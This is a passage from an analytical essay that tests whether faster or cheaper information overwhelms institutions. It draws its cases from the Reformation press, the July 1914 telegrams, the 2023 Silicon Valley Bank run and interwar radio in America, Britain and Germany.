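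Dittmar and Seabold then connected pamphlets with legal change. From 1521, German cities began to pass Reformation laws, which changed church services, set up public schools and expanded public services. Before 1517, the cities that later passed these laws had printed much the same religious material as the others, but their output diverged in the 1520s. The estimates, which again use printers' deaths, imply that doubling a city's early Protestant output made such a law roughly 12 to 24 percentage points more likely. The lowest estimate, from comparing cities within the same region, was not statistically significant, partly because there were too few deaths to compare. *Media, markets and institutional change*, an earlier paper from the same project, reports that competition among printers mattered most where city governments had the least independence from their lords.

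The studies by Rubin and by Dittmar and Seabold measured religious change, not unrest. A city council that hired a Lutheran preacher and opened a school replaced one set of rules with another, sometimes quite peacefully. The studies are therefore good evidence that printing could help to change an institution, but they provide little evidence about whether printing destabilised society.

### Eisenstein and Johns

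In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that print itself transformed Europe. Scribes added mistakes every time they copied a text, whereas printers could correct them from one edition to the next. Scholars in distant cities could consult the same page of the same book, compare results and build on them. Eisenstein called this stability "typographical fixity" and connected it with the Reformation and the rise of modern science. Print also let people quietly support a distant cause, even if nobody in their own parish was preaching it.

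Adrian Johns challenged this in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), arguing that printing a text does not in itself make it reliable. Printers made mistakes, pirates reprinted books without permission, and copies of the same edition could differ. By his account, a pirated version of Luther's German Bible was on sale before the authorised one. Johns concentrated on seventeenth-century London, where the Stationers' Company, the guild of printers and booksellers, registered titles and punished piracy. The Royal Society, a club for experimental science, kept a register to settle who had discovered something first. In his view, readers came to trust print because people in groups like these worked to make it trustworthy.

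Eisenstein and Johns continued the argument in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. They differ over whether the reliability of print caused the new ways of trading and checking books or resulted from them. Johns seems to have the better case on reliability, and the evidence on competition also suggests that a press's effects depended on how people organised the business around it. But Eisenstein's point about the speed and scale of copying still holds. Rubin notes Johns's finding that handwritten copying survived for more than a century after Gutenberg, but replies that the Reformation depended on how quickly presses could reproduce a text.

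Johns describes people building new institutions over generations to make print trustworthy. His account may sound like the mismatch theory because the process was so slow, but the theory is mainly about old institutions that failed to keep up. Early readers could be confused by unreliable books even if no court or university had become worse at its job.

### Wars, princes and China

The worst wars came long after the press. The French Wars of Religion began in 1562 and the Thirty Years' War in 1618, about 160 years after Gutenberg's Bible. In Germany, the Peace of Augsburg of 1555 allowed most princes to choose the religion of their territory, and no general religious war followed for more than sixty years. Printing continued to spread in the meantime, from 150 European cities with an active printer in 1550 to 188 in 1575, by Dittmar and Seabold's count.

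The Peasants' War of 1524 to 1526 is the best example of violence that followed quickly. Printers produced about 25 editions of the rebels' Twelve Articles within weeks, and the rebels borrowed some of their language from the reformers. But they also demanded relief from serfdom, rents and tithes, and English peasants had revolted over similar burdens in 1381, before Europe had the printing press.

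Princes, taxes and doctrine all drove the later conflicts. Some German councillors hoped to take over Church property. The Dutch revolted against Spain over new taxes and lost privileges as well as the persecution of Protestants. Catholic France entered the Thirty Years' War in 1635 on the side of Protestant Sweden, a choice better explained by its rivalry with the Habsburgs than by pamphlets. People also wanted to escape damnation, a much stronger motive than most political disputes offer. Dittmar and Meisenzahl, in *The Protestant Reformation, Economic Institutions, and Development*, found that an additional plague outbreak in the early 1500s made a city 10 to 25 percent more likely to adopt the Reformation's new laws, because Protestants and Catholics offered different responses to plague.

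Societies also broke down without printing. After a Church council burned the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus in 1415, his followers fought a long war and defeated several crusades, decades before Gutenberg's press. The Ottoman Empire faced large rebellions in Anatolia around 1600, although it had no official press for Turkish books until the 1720s.

Political breakdown sometimes preceded a surge in print. In England, Charles I's government was already in crisis in 1641, when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the court that enforced press controls. Pamphlet publishing then surged, and the London bookseller George Thomason collected about 22,000 printed items over the next two decades. The pamphlets may have made the civil war worse, but they appeared partly because the government had lost control.

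China is the hardest comparison for a simple version of the theory. Chinese printers were using carved wooden blocks by about the eighth century, and the oldest surviving dated printed book is from 868. The government sponsored a printed edition of the Confucian classics in the tenth century, and Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay around 1040. China had many rebellions and changes of dynasty over the following centuries, but historians do not attribute any split there to printing in the way that many do for the Reformation.

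Several differences may explain why printing did not cause a similar rupture in China. China had no single church that controlled access to salvation, so pamphleteers had no such monopoly to break. The state printed books itself and used examinations to reward people who mastered the approved ones. Publishers could also print a few copies from stored woodblocks whenever someone wanted them, whereas a European press had to sell a whole edition. This last difference makes China an imperfect test of the effects of cheap European printing. Still, the comparison suggests that printing needs particular political and religious conditions to produce a rupture.

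Commercial publishing boomed in China from the sixteenth century and the Ming dynasty fell in 1644, but historians usually blame the fall on famine, empty treasuries, rebel armies and the Manchu invasion.

### Learning to manage too many books

People took a long time to develop tools for coping with print, though some were older than the press. Scholars made alphabetical indexes to the Bible and other works in the thirteenth century. Printing made indexes more useful because one set of page numbers worked for every copy of an edition.

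Reference books helped readers find the titles they needed. In 1545 the Swiss scholar Conrad Gessner published a catalogue that tried to list every known work in Latin, Greek and Hebrew, covering about 3,000 authors. Other compilers gathered extracts under headings so readers did not have to go through the originals. These books added to the number in print, but a good one saved its readers far more reading than it required.

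Learned journals began in 1665, with the *Journal des sçavans* in Paris and the *Philosophical Transactions* in London. They reported discoveries and described new books, which helped readers decide what to ignore, though modern peer review came much later. Rulers had granted individual printers temporary monopolies since the fifteenth century, but Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710 gave authors a general copyright in new books, which lasted fourteen years and could be renewed once if the author was still alive.

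| Adaptation | Early landmark | Years after Gutenberg's Bible (1455) |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of known books | Gessner, 1545 | 90 |
| General list of banned books | Roman Index, 1559 | 104 |
| Learned journal | *Journal des sçavans*, 1665 | 210 |
| Copyright by statute | Statute of Anne, 1710 | 255 |

Europe was not in difficulty for the whole of these gaps. Nobody needed a learned journal in 1470, when there were few new findings to report, and people solved some problems informally long before they wrote laws about them.

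### How the predictions fare

The timing prediction does fairly well within the German lands, where early presses and competing printers preceded the adoption of Protestantism. It does worse across Europe, because Italy had many presses and stayed Catholic. It also depends on the starting date. The press arrived in the 1450s, and for decades the Church was its best customer. If the relevant shock was instead the cheap German pamphlet of 1517, trouble followed almost at once. This is a reasonable reading of Pettegree's account, but a prediction has little value if we can choose the starting date after seeing when the trouble began.

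The Reformation gives little support to the exposure prediction. The Church did not have to answer every pamphlet and could choose which cases to hear, yet it lost authority over large parts of Europe. This is evidence against overload as the explanation, but not against loss of gatekeeping.

The dates fit the repair prediction badly. Treaties and edicts ended the main religious wars by 1648, before learned journals or statutory copyright existed and while the number of books was still growing. The Catholic Church recovered ground in Austria and elsewhere after it issued the Index, but it also reformed its clergy and had the support of Habsburg rulers willing to use force, so it is very hard to tell how much of the recovery came from controlling books.

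The Reformation is the best historical case for the escalation prediction, since the Church lost authority before major wars in several countries, and religion was one of the things people fought over. Printing probably made the split larger and harder to reverse. However, the studies by Rubin and by Dittmar and Seabold only provide evidence for the link between printing and religious change. The link from religious change to war also required armies, rival dynasties and rulers who thought they had something to gain, and neither study tests how much printing affected those.

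## The telegraph in July 1914 and the bank runs of March 2023

The Reformation took decades, so it is poor evidence about institutions that have only days or hours to respond. Two later events happened much faster. In the summer of 1914 European governments exchanged threats by telegraph, and a general war began twelve days after the first ultimatum. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day, and regulators closed it the next morning. In both cases the speed of messages seems to have mattered more than their number.

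### From the ultimatum to the war

On 28 June 1914 in Sarajevo, a Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, and Germany promised its support on 5 and 6 July. For the next two weeks very little happened in public.

At 6 p.m. on 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum and 48 hours to accept it. Vienna had waited for the French president to finish a state visit to Russia, France's ally, so that the two countries could not easily agree on a response while he was at sea. Serbia replied minutes before the deadline. It accepted most of the demands but refused to let Austro-Hungarian officials join a criminal inquiry on its soil. The Austro-Hungarian envoy broke off relations and caught the 6.30 train out of Belgrade.

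Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia by telegram on 28 July. That morning the German emperor, Wilhelm II, had read Serbia's reply and decided that it removed any reason for war. He wanted Austria-Hungary to occupy Belgrade and then negotiate. His chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, sent a weakened version of this proposal to Vienna late that evening, after the declaration.

In the early hours of 29 July Wilhelm and his cousin, Tsar Nicholas II of Russia, telegraphed each other asking for help in keeping the peace, and their messages crossed. Nicholas approved general mobilisation, which would call up the whole Russian army, then cancelled it that evening after another telegram from Wilhelm. On the afternoon of 30 July his ministers and generals persuaded him to approve it again. His chief of staff had said that he would then smash his own telephone so that nobody could reach him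 to cancel the order again.

Berlin was sending mixed messages too. Bethmann urged Vienna to accept mediation while Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German general staff, urged it to mobilise, and the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister asked who was in charge in Berlin. On 31 July Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stand its army down. France and Germany both mobilised on the afternoon of 1 August, and Germany declared war on Russia that evening. It declared war on France on 3 August and invaded Belgium on 4 August, which brought Britain into the war.

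### Did the telegraph cause the haste?

The historian Stephen Kern argued in *The Culture of Time and Space* (1983) that diplomacy failed in July 1914 partly because ambassadors and ministers could not keep up with the telegraph and the telephone. Governments set deadlines that left no time to consult, and messages crossed or arrived after events had overtaken them. Nickles argues more broadly in *Under the Wire* that the telegraph sped up disputes, which invited more emotional decisions by statesmen, and that public opinion often pushed towards war when a crisis lasted only days.

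The usual contrast is the *Trent* affair. On 8 November 1861, during the American Civil War, a US warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* and seized two Confederate envoys. The first transatlantic cable had failed within weeks in 1858 and a lasting one did not open until 1866, so the news reached London only on 27 November. The British cabinet drafted an angry demand for the envoys' release, which Prince Albert, Queen Victoria's husband, softened to give the Americans a way to back down. The demand reached Washington by ship on 18 December. The British ambassador waited a few days before formally presenting it, then allowed seven days for an answer. On 26 December, 48 days after the seizure, Abraham Lincoln's cabinet agreed to release the envoys.

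Slow mail probably helped here, because American celebrations of the seizure had faded by the time the demand arrived. But slow mail can also help start wars. In June 1812 the British government announced the repeal of trade restrictions that had angered the United States. Two days later, before the news could cross the Atlantic, the United States declared war over the restrictions and other grievances. In January 1815 the two armies fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after their diplomats had signed a peace treaty in Europe. Nickles uses the crisis of 1812 as one of his cases, and according to the Publishers Weekly review of *Under the Wire*, he concludes that telegraphy did not always deprive diplomats abroad of their autonomy.

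The July crisis was also slower than it looks. It lasted 37 days from the assassination to Britain's entry, not much shorter than the *Trent* affair. Vienna had 25 days to cool down before it issued the ultimatum, and it spent them securing German support and drafting terms it expected Serbia to refuse. The telegraph made a 48-hour deadline practical, but Austria-Hungary set one because it wanted a short war with Serbia rather than a long negotiation.

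Military plans explain much of the haste that followed. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before the slower Russian army was ready. Every day of Russian mobilisation left Germany less time to do this. On 1 August a telegram from the German ambassador in London suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war, and Wilhelm wanted to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that he could not improvise the deployment of a million men. His staff had stopped updating its plan for a war against Russia alone the year before, and a slower telegraph would not have given him another plan. A second telegram that night made clear that there was no British offer.

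The strongest reason to doubt the telegraph's importance is that governments had used it in many earlier crises that ended peacefully. Telegraph lines had linked the main European capitals since the 1850s. Britain and France settled their confrontation at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, and the powers avoided war with each other in two crises over Morocco and one over Bosnia between 1905 and 1911. During the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, their ambassadors met in London to contain the fighting. Historians still disagree sharply about 1914. Fritz Fischer blamed Germany's leaders, for example, while Christopher Clark spreads the responsibility more widely, but such historians mostly argue about decisions and alliances rather than the telegraph.

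A weaker form of Kern's argument still holds. The crossed telegrams resemble the earlier delay equation, in which acting forcefully on old information makes a problem worse. A few more days might have let Wilhelm's second thoughts reach Vienna in time. That would make the telegraph one of several things that turned a dangerous crisis into a war, though it is hard to say how much it contributed.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

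Banks promise to repay deposits on demand but tie up most of the money for years. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained why this makes even a sound bank fragile. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 and holds bonds that will pay $100 if it waits, but only $80 if it sells them today. Everyone gets paid if they all wait, but if they all run, the first in the queue share the $80 and the rest get nothing. A depositor who expects a run should therefore join it at once, even if she thinks the bank is sound. Fast communication matters because it can change what each depositor expects the others to do.

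Silicon Valley Bank had financial weaknesses before the run. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022 it had unrealised losses of $15.2 billion on the bonds it intended to hold to maturity, against total capital of $15.5 billion, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). About 94 percent of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit of $250,000 per depositor at each bank.

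The Federal Reserve's (2023) review outlines events after 8 March but excludes them from its formal scope, so an hourly account also needs other sources. On Wednesday 8 March the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Silvergate, another Californian bank, said the same day that it was closing down.

At about 9 a.m. in New York (6 a.m. in California) on Thursday, the number of tweets containing the bank's stock ticker jumped. Cookson and Schiller found that tweets using its ordinary name followed about two and a half hours later, so investors seem to have noticed before the general public. Customers then asked to withdraw about $42 billion within eight hours, a quarter of the bank's $166 billion in deposits, according to the state's bank regulator, California DFPI (2023). At the close of business the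 bank had a negative cash balance of about $958 million, according to the regulator's closure order (California DFPI, 2023).

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that its staff spent that afternoon and evening, and the next morning, helping the bank pledge collateral for emergency loans from the discount window (Insurance Journal, *Fed Official Tells Congress Many to Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure*, 2023). The bank had not tested its ability to borrow there in 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* reports that between Thursday evening and Friday morning the bank told supervisors it expected to lose more than $100 billion in deposits on Friday. The state closed it that morning.

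The money that left and the money about to leave came to roughly 85 percent of deposits. The Federal Reserve compares the run with two from the financial crisis of 2008:

| Bank | Withdrawals | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachovia, 2008 | $10 billion | 8 days | $1.25 billion |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | $19 billion | 16 days | $1.2 billion |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | over $40 billion | 1 day | over $40 billion |

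Supervisors had been slow for reasons unrelated to Twitter. In November 2021, sixteen months before the run, they identified serious weaknesses in how the bank managed its cash. They later spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it. The review attributes the delays to a search for consensus and ever more evidence, a shift towards lighter regulation, and stretched resources. Between 2016 and 2022 the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent while the banking sector's assets grew by 37 percent. The decision delay was long even though supervisors already had much of the information they needed.

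### Tweets and large depositors

Patrick McHenry, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, called this "the first Twitter fueled bank run". Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, tested the idea across American banks by measuring how much Twitter users had discussed each one before the crisis. Heavily discussed banks lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock-market value during the run. They also lost more deposits that quarter if they had the classic weaknesses that invite runs. An earlier version of the paper put the extra loss in stock-market value at 6.6 points.

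During the run, a burst of tweets about a bank predicted falls in its share price over the following hours. Widely retweeted posts added to the risk, but negative wording did not. This fits Diamond and Dybvig's account fairly well, because a depositor doesn't need a persuasive argument that the bank is failing to withdraw her money if she can see that thousands of other people are paying attention to it.

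However, share prices are an imperfect guide to withdrawals. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used confidential records of payments between banks. They counted a run when a bank's net outflow on any day between 9 and 14 March exceeded its usual level by more than five standard deviations, and found runs at 22 of the 663 banks they studied. Of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20 percent, only nine suffered a run.

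The dollar value of payments leaving the 22 banks rose much more than the number of payments, which means a few very large depositors moved most of the money. Banks with less capital and with larger, more concentrated uninsured deposits were more likely to suffer a run. Cipriani and colleagues found almost no sign of a run by ordinary households. They also cite the economist Jonathan Rose's point that electronic wire transfers, which make fast and large runs possible, were already prominent in the 1984 run on the Chicago bank Continental Illinois.

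Concentration does not fully explain the runs either. Many banks with weaker finances escaped, and banks with publicly traded shares were much more likely to suffer a run, which suggests that a visible share price helped depositors to coordinate. Most of the money withdrawn on Friday 10 March left after regulators announced the closure of Silicon Valley Bank. Cipriani and colleagues give weight to both kinds of cause in the abstract they revised in June 2026.

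The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. A bank can lose a quarter of its deposits in a day only if relatively few customers hold most of the money, and public signals such as tweets help to determine which weak bank they leave and when. The separate effect of Twitter on Silicon Valley Bank is probably impossible to measure, because the customers already knew one another. Barr (2023) says in *Bank Oversight* that venture capital firms and other ties linked them and that they "essentially acted together". Investors could also have telephoned start-ups, and those calls would not appear in any record of tweets.

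### How the authorities stopped the runs

Regulators usually close a failing bank after business on a Friday, which gives them a weekend to prepare while the payment system is shut. This time they could not wait until the afternoon, but they still had the weekend. On Sunday 12 March the Treasury secretary approved an exception to the normal limit on deposit insurance, so that federal insurers would cover every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York, which had also failed after a run. Shareholders lost their money. The Federal Reserve also offered banks loans of up to a year against safe government-backed bonds, valued at par. A bank with a bond that would repay $100 but had a market value of $85 could borrow $100 against it, so it no longer had to sell at a loss.

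The guarantee did not stop the runs at once. Large depositors ran on 19 banks on Monday, perhaps because the guarantee formally covered only the two that had failed. They withdrew money throughout the day, so these were not just orders left over from the weekend. Liberty Street Economics (2024), the New York Federal Reserve's blog, shows that the outflows stopped on 14 March. The banks that survived had mostly replaced the lost money by borrowing rather than selling bonds. By the end of June their deposits had, on average, recovered relative to those of other banks, though they had to pay higher interest. First Republic, a large Californian bank, failed on 1 May.

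GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, judged that the guarantee probably helped prevent further instability, but could not tell what would have happened without it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which runs the insurance scheme, estimated in remarks republished by Compliance Alliance that the two failures cost its fund $18.5 billion. About $15.8 billion of this paid for deposits above the normal limit.

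### Deposit insurance and trading halts

Deposit insurance removes the reason to rush to withdraw money. In March 1933, after waves of runs, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every American bank for about a week, and Congress created federal insurance later that year. Around 4,000 banks had failed or suspended business in 1933, but only nine insured banks failed in 1934. Insurance was not the only reason for the drop, since the weakest banks never reopened after the closure. Still, ordinary households stayed calm in 2023, as one would expect of people whose savings were safe.

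Customers with full insurance have little reason to avoid a reckless bank, a moral hazard that GAO raised about the 2023 guarantee. The insurance limit keeps some pressure on banks to be careful, but a company with a monthly payroll of several million dollars can easily exceed it.

Trading halts use delay instead. After American share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day in October 1987, exchanges introduced automatic pauses known as circuit breakers. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 percent, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20 percent. The pause is meant to let investors find out what has happened and look for buyers. The 7 percent rule took effect four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

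The prospect of a pause can also make people rush. In January 2016 China introduced circuit breakers with lower thresholds of 5 and 7 percent. Traders sold quickly to avoid being unable to sell later. The market hit both thresholds on the first day, and on the fourth trading day it closed after less than half an hour. The regulator then withdrew the scheme.

The same problem makes it hard to pause withdrawals from a bank. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a bank can prevent a run by promising to stop paying once the normal number of customers have withdrawn, because the others then know that enough money will remain for them. This works only if the bank knows how many customers really need their cash. At Silicon Valley Bank, where start-ups kept their payroll money, a freeze would have hurt many healthy companies.

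### Repair without escalation

A bank has the three features in the exposure prediction: any customer can ask for money, the bank must pay, and its cash is limited. The repair prediction also fits March 2023 fairly well, because the runs ended two days after the authorities restored confidence and lending capacity. The authorities did this without slowing down Twitter or the payment system, and they could act quickly because Congress had given them the necessary power in 1991. Slow institutions can evidently respond to fast events if they settle in advance who may act and how. Yet the rescue could not repair Silicon Valley Bank, and the Federal Reserve thought that better preparation for emergency borrowing would probably have made the failure more orderly without preventing it.

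Diplomacy has used a different remedy, faster communication. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about half a day to reach Washington and be translated, so the two governments set up a direct line in 1963. They chose written messages over a telephone, which left each side time to think before answering. Their choice to speed up communication suggests that speed alone was not the danger in 1914.

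The escalation prediction fails for 2023, at least under a strict definition of social instability. The United States had 22 bank runs and no riots, and most customers of those banks may not have noticed. The quick rescue may partly explain this. The German government protected the economy much less well when Danatbank, a large bank, collapsed in July 1931. Sebastian Doerr and three co-authors found in *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (2022) that support for the Nazis then rose more in the places most exposed to the bank. The run on Danatbank spread without social media, and its political damage probably came more from lost jobs and incomes than from the speed of withdrawals.

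The July 1914 crisis ended in a general war, but it is weak evidence for the theory because governments started the war themselves. Foreign ministries could not keep up partly because armies had prepared to move faster than diplomats could negotiate. The armies' timetables depended on railways as well as telegraphs, and on generals' belief that the side to mobilise second would lose.

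## Radio between the world wars

A telegram in 1914 went to one office, but a radio broadcast could reach millions of homes at once. Regular broadcasting began in the United States in November 1920, when a Pittsburgh station announced the results of the presidential election. By 1930 about 40 percent of American families owned a set, and by 1940 about 80 percent did.

Listening to the radio was cheap, but broadcasting required a transmitter, a frequency that nobody nearby was using, and usually a licence. Printing had made it faster and cheaper to reach the public, and many people could use it. Radio was faster still, but very few people could broadcast, so it helps to show whether speed alone can overwhelm institutions.

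### Who could broadcast

Two stations that use the same frequency in the same area drown each other out. An American law of 1912, written mainly for ships and amateurs, required the secretary of commerce to license practically anyone who applied. The secretary tried to keep stations apart by assigning frequencies and hours, but in 1926 a federal court ruled that he had no power to enforce them. Almost 200 new stations went on the air in about seven months, and many stations changed frequency or raised their power as they pleased. The Supreme Court later wrote that, as a result, "nobody could be heard."

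Congress passed the Radio Act in February 1927, creating a Federal Radio Commission that could refuse a licence unless the station served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The number of stations fell from more than 700 to about 600 by the end of the decade. Congress had adapted the law to broadcasting a little over six years after broadcasting began, and less than a year after the old rules collapsed.

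Britain avoided the problem almost entirely. The Post Office already controlled wireless licences under a 1904 law, and its officials had seen how crowded the American airwaves were becoming. In 1922 they steered rival radio manufacturers into forming a single British Broadcasting Company, which became a public corporation in 1927. Listeners paid for it through an annual licence fee.

German broadcasting began in October 1923, also under the Post Office, which soon held a controlling interest in the regional companies. The government supervised the news and kept party politics mostly off the air. In 1932 Franz von Papen's government bought out the remaining private shareholders and tightened central control.

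These responses were much quicker than the Church's response to printing. Governments already regulated telegraphs and ships' wireless, and could extend those powers to broadcasting. This fits Huntington's suggestion that institutions cope better with familiar kinds of challenge.

Control of the airwaves could also help a government through unrest. During Britain's General Strike of May 1926, most newspapers stopped printing and many people relied on the BBC for news. Winston Churchill wanted the government to take over the BBC. The cabinet did not do so, but the BBC kept the Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, off the air and delayed a conciliatory appeal by the archbishop of Canterbury. John Reith, who ran the company, wrote in his diary that ministers "know that they can trust us not to be really impartial." The strike ended after nine days for several reasons, including the trade union leaders'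 fear of losing control of it, so nobody can say how much radio contributed.

### Father Coughlin and the 1936 election

American licensing limited the number of stations but left most of them in private hands, and their owners sold airtime. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, first broadcast religious talks and turned to politics in the Depression. The CBS network dropped him in 1931 because he refused to tone down his attacks on bankers. He then bought time from individual stations, and by 1936 he was on 33 of them and had about 30 million weekly listeners.

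Coughlin at first supported President Franklin Roosevelt, under the slogan "Roosevelt or ruin". By 1936 he was calling Roosevelt a tool of bankers and communists, and he had helped found the Union Party to run against him. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, measured how much Coughlin's opposition reduced Roosevelt's vote in that year's election.

Coughlin's stations were mostly in large northern cities, so simply comparing places that could hear him with places that could not would be misleading. Wang therefore calculated the signal each county received and the signal it would have received if the land were flat. Two counties equally close to equally powerful stations can get different reception because a hill blocks the signal to one of them. Since the hill is probably unrelated to how people vote, comparing such counties comes fairly close to an experiment.

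Across 1,978 counties outside the South, a signal one standard deviation stronger (a typical difference between counties) from stations carrying Coughlin lowered Roosevelt's share of the vote by 2.4 percentage points. Most of those votes went to the Republican, Alf Landon. The loss was about 3.4 points in the most heavily Catholic counties. Exposure to network stations that did not carry Coughlin made little difference, so radio in general was not the cause. In pairs of neighbouring counties where one had much better reception, the estimated loss was 1.5 to 2.1 points.

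Wang left out the South because Coughlin had no stations and few potential listeners there. This is reasonable, but with the South included, the estimate falls to 1.4 points and is no longer statistically significant.

Wang also estimated a persuasion rate of about 28 percent, meaning that Coughlin's broadcasts won over about 28 of every 100 listeners who would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt. For every 100 people, the stronger signal added about 12 regular listeners and reduced Roosevelt's vote by 2.4, so about 20 of every 100 extra listeners abandoned him. Wang estimated that about 71 of every 100 voters would have chosen Roosevelt without Coughlin, so the rate is 20 out of 71.

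The 28 percent is less certain than the vote estimate. It relies on a poll from April 1938 that asked people whether they had listened regularly before the election 17 months earlier. The poll located respondents only by state, so Wang had to match listening to average signal strength across whole states. Statistical error alone gives a range of about 11 to 46 percent.

Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states anyway. The estimates imply that if every state had received a signal one standard deviation stronger, he would have lost only one more state, New Hampshire. Losing votes to a hostile broadcaster is also an ordinary part of democracy, and the election itself worked as usual.

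Coughlin's later broadcasts are a more serious concern, because he became openly anti-Semitic in 1938. Wang found that cities with better reception in 1939 were roughly 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation, in 1940. The same cities had not been noticeably more likely to have a branch of its forerunner in 1934, which suggests that they were not simply more sympathetic to Nazism from the start. But only about 6 percent of the cities in the sample had a Bund branch, so the direction of the estimate is more believable than its size.

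Removing Coughlin did not quickly undo his influence. In 1939 the broadcasters' trade association barred stations from selling time for controversial talks, and he was off the air by the spring of 1940. Counties where his broadcasts came in more clearly in 1936 still gave Roosevelt less support in 1940 and 1944. Wang said in an American Economic Association interview, *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), that counties with higher literacy were less affected.

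### Banks, senators and the mail

Radio did put pressure on some institutions. Lee and Kaufman (2025), in *A Blueprint for Panic*, used differences in reception caused by geography, much as Wang did, and found that counties more exposed to Coughlin's broadcasts had more bank failures during the Depression. They also found that the broadcasts lowered the share prices of Detroit banks during the city's 1933 panic.

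Roosevelt used radio to calm depositors in March 1933. The evening before banks began to reopen after the national closure, he explained to about 60 million listeners how the reopening would work. Within two weeks Americans had returned more than half of the cash they had been hoarding. The speech was not the only cause, because an emergency law had put the government's credit behind the reopened banks, but it at least shows that fast communication can help to end a panic as well as spread one.

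Listeners could also reply to broadcasts. Coughlin received more than 10,000 letters a day in the mid-1930s and hired over 100 clerks to handle them. In January 1935 he asked his audience to telegraph their senators and oppose American membership of the World Court. Tens of thousands of telegrams arrived, and two days after the broadcast the treaty fell seven votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The Hearst newspapers had also campaigned against it. Some senators probably mistook the volume of telegrams for a fair sample of opinion, which is a problem of screening rather than speed. The Senate was not overloaded in the queue model's sense, since it had only one vote to hold and held it on time.

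### German radio before and after Hitler took office

In Germany the same stations went from favouring the Weimar government to promoting the Nazis within a few weeks. The Weimar government, which ran the country's first full democracy, began broadcasting political news favourable to itself in 1929. The Nazis had little access, apart from some airtime in 1932, until President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Hitler spoke on the radio two days later, and his ministers filled the schedules with Nazi speeches until the election of 5 March. Opponents in Stuttgart cut a cable with an axe to stop one of Hitler's broadcasts.

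*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares voting in areas with better and worse access to radio across these elections. When the broadcasts favoured the Weimar government, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with better access. In the campaign of early 1933, better access helped the Nazis instead.

Wang's survey of earlier research converts the results of Adena and colleagues into persuasion rates, alongside those for other broadcasts:

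| Broadcasts | Vote | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-government German radio | Against extremist parties, September 1930 | 36.8% |
| Nazi-controlled German radio | For the Nazis, March 1933 | 8.9% |
| Father Coughlin | Against Roosevelt, 1936 | 28.1% |
| Fox News | For Republican presidential candidates, 1996 to 2000 | 11.6% |

The two German figures measure different things, so they don't show that democrats were four times as persuasive as Nazis. The first concerns votes against all extremist parties, including the Communists. The second comes from an election in which the Nazis had already won over many of the voters who were easiest to persuade, and in which police and stormtroopers were attacking the Nazis' opponents. The reversal in the political effect of good reception is more informative than the exact percentages, because the transmitters and the hills around them stayed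 much the same.

The design also depends on the assumption that, without political broadcasts, the vote would have changed in much the same way in areas with good and bad reception. Because it compares areas with one another, it cannot show what would have happened in a Germany without radio. The national results suggest that radio was not essential to Hitler's rise. The Nazis won 2.6 percent of the vote in 1928, 18.3 percent in September 1930 and 37.3 percent in July 1932, mostly without the help of the state's stations. They took 43.9 percent in March 1933. Pro-government radio had slowed their rise without stopping it, and Nazi radio began only after Hitler became chancellor.

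Radio mattered more in building the dictatorship. Adena and colleagues found that it helped the Nazis recruit party members, and later encouraged anti-Semitic acts and denunciations of Jews. The effect depended on listeners' existing beliefs. It was strongest where anti-Semitism had a long history, and the broadcasts backfired where it had little.

### Was radio the wrong kind of shock?

Between January and February 1933, German radio went from protecting the republic to helping its enemies. Broadcasts were just as fast as before, so speed cannot explain the change, but control of the stations can. Britain's single broadcaster helped the government through a strike, while America's commercial stations carried both Roosevelt and the priest who wanted him out of office. A theory based only on the speed of information would predict much the same trouble in all three countries.

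A defender of the mismatch theory can reply that radio was not the kind of shock the theory describes. Frequencies were scarce, so a government could decide who broadcast, whereas cheap printing and the internet took away governments' control over who could reach the public. Radio also didn't add to the lawsuits courts had to hear or the papers universities had to judge. On this view, information became faster between the wars but gatekeepers survived, so it is unsurprising that the outcome depended on who the gatekeepers were.

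Much of this is right. Radio did little to cause overload or to make weak submissions easier to produce, and any harm it did came mostly from what the people who controlled the microphone chose to say.

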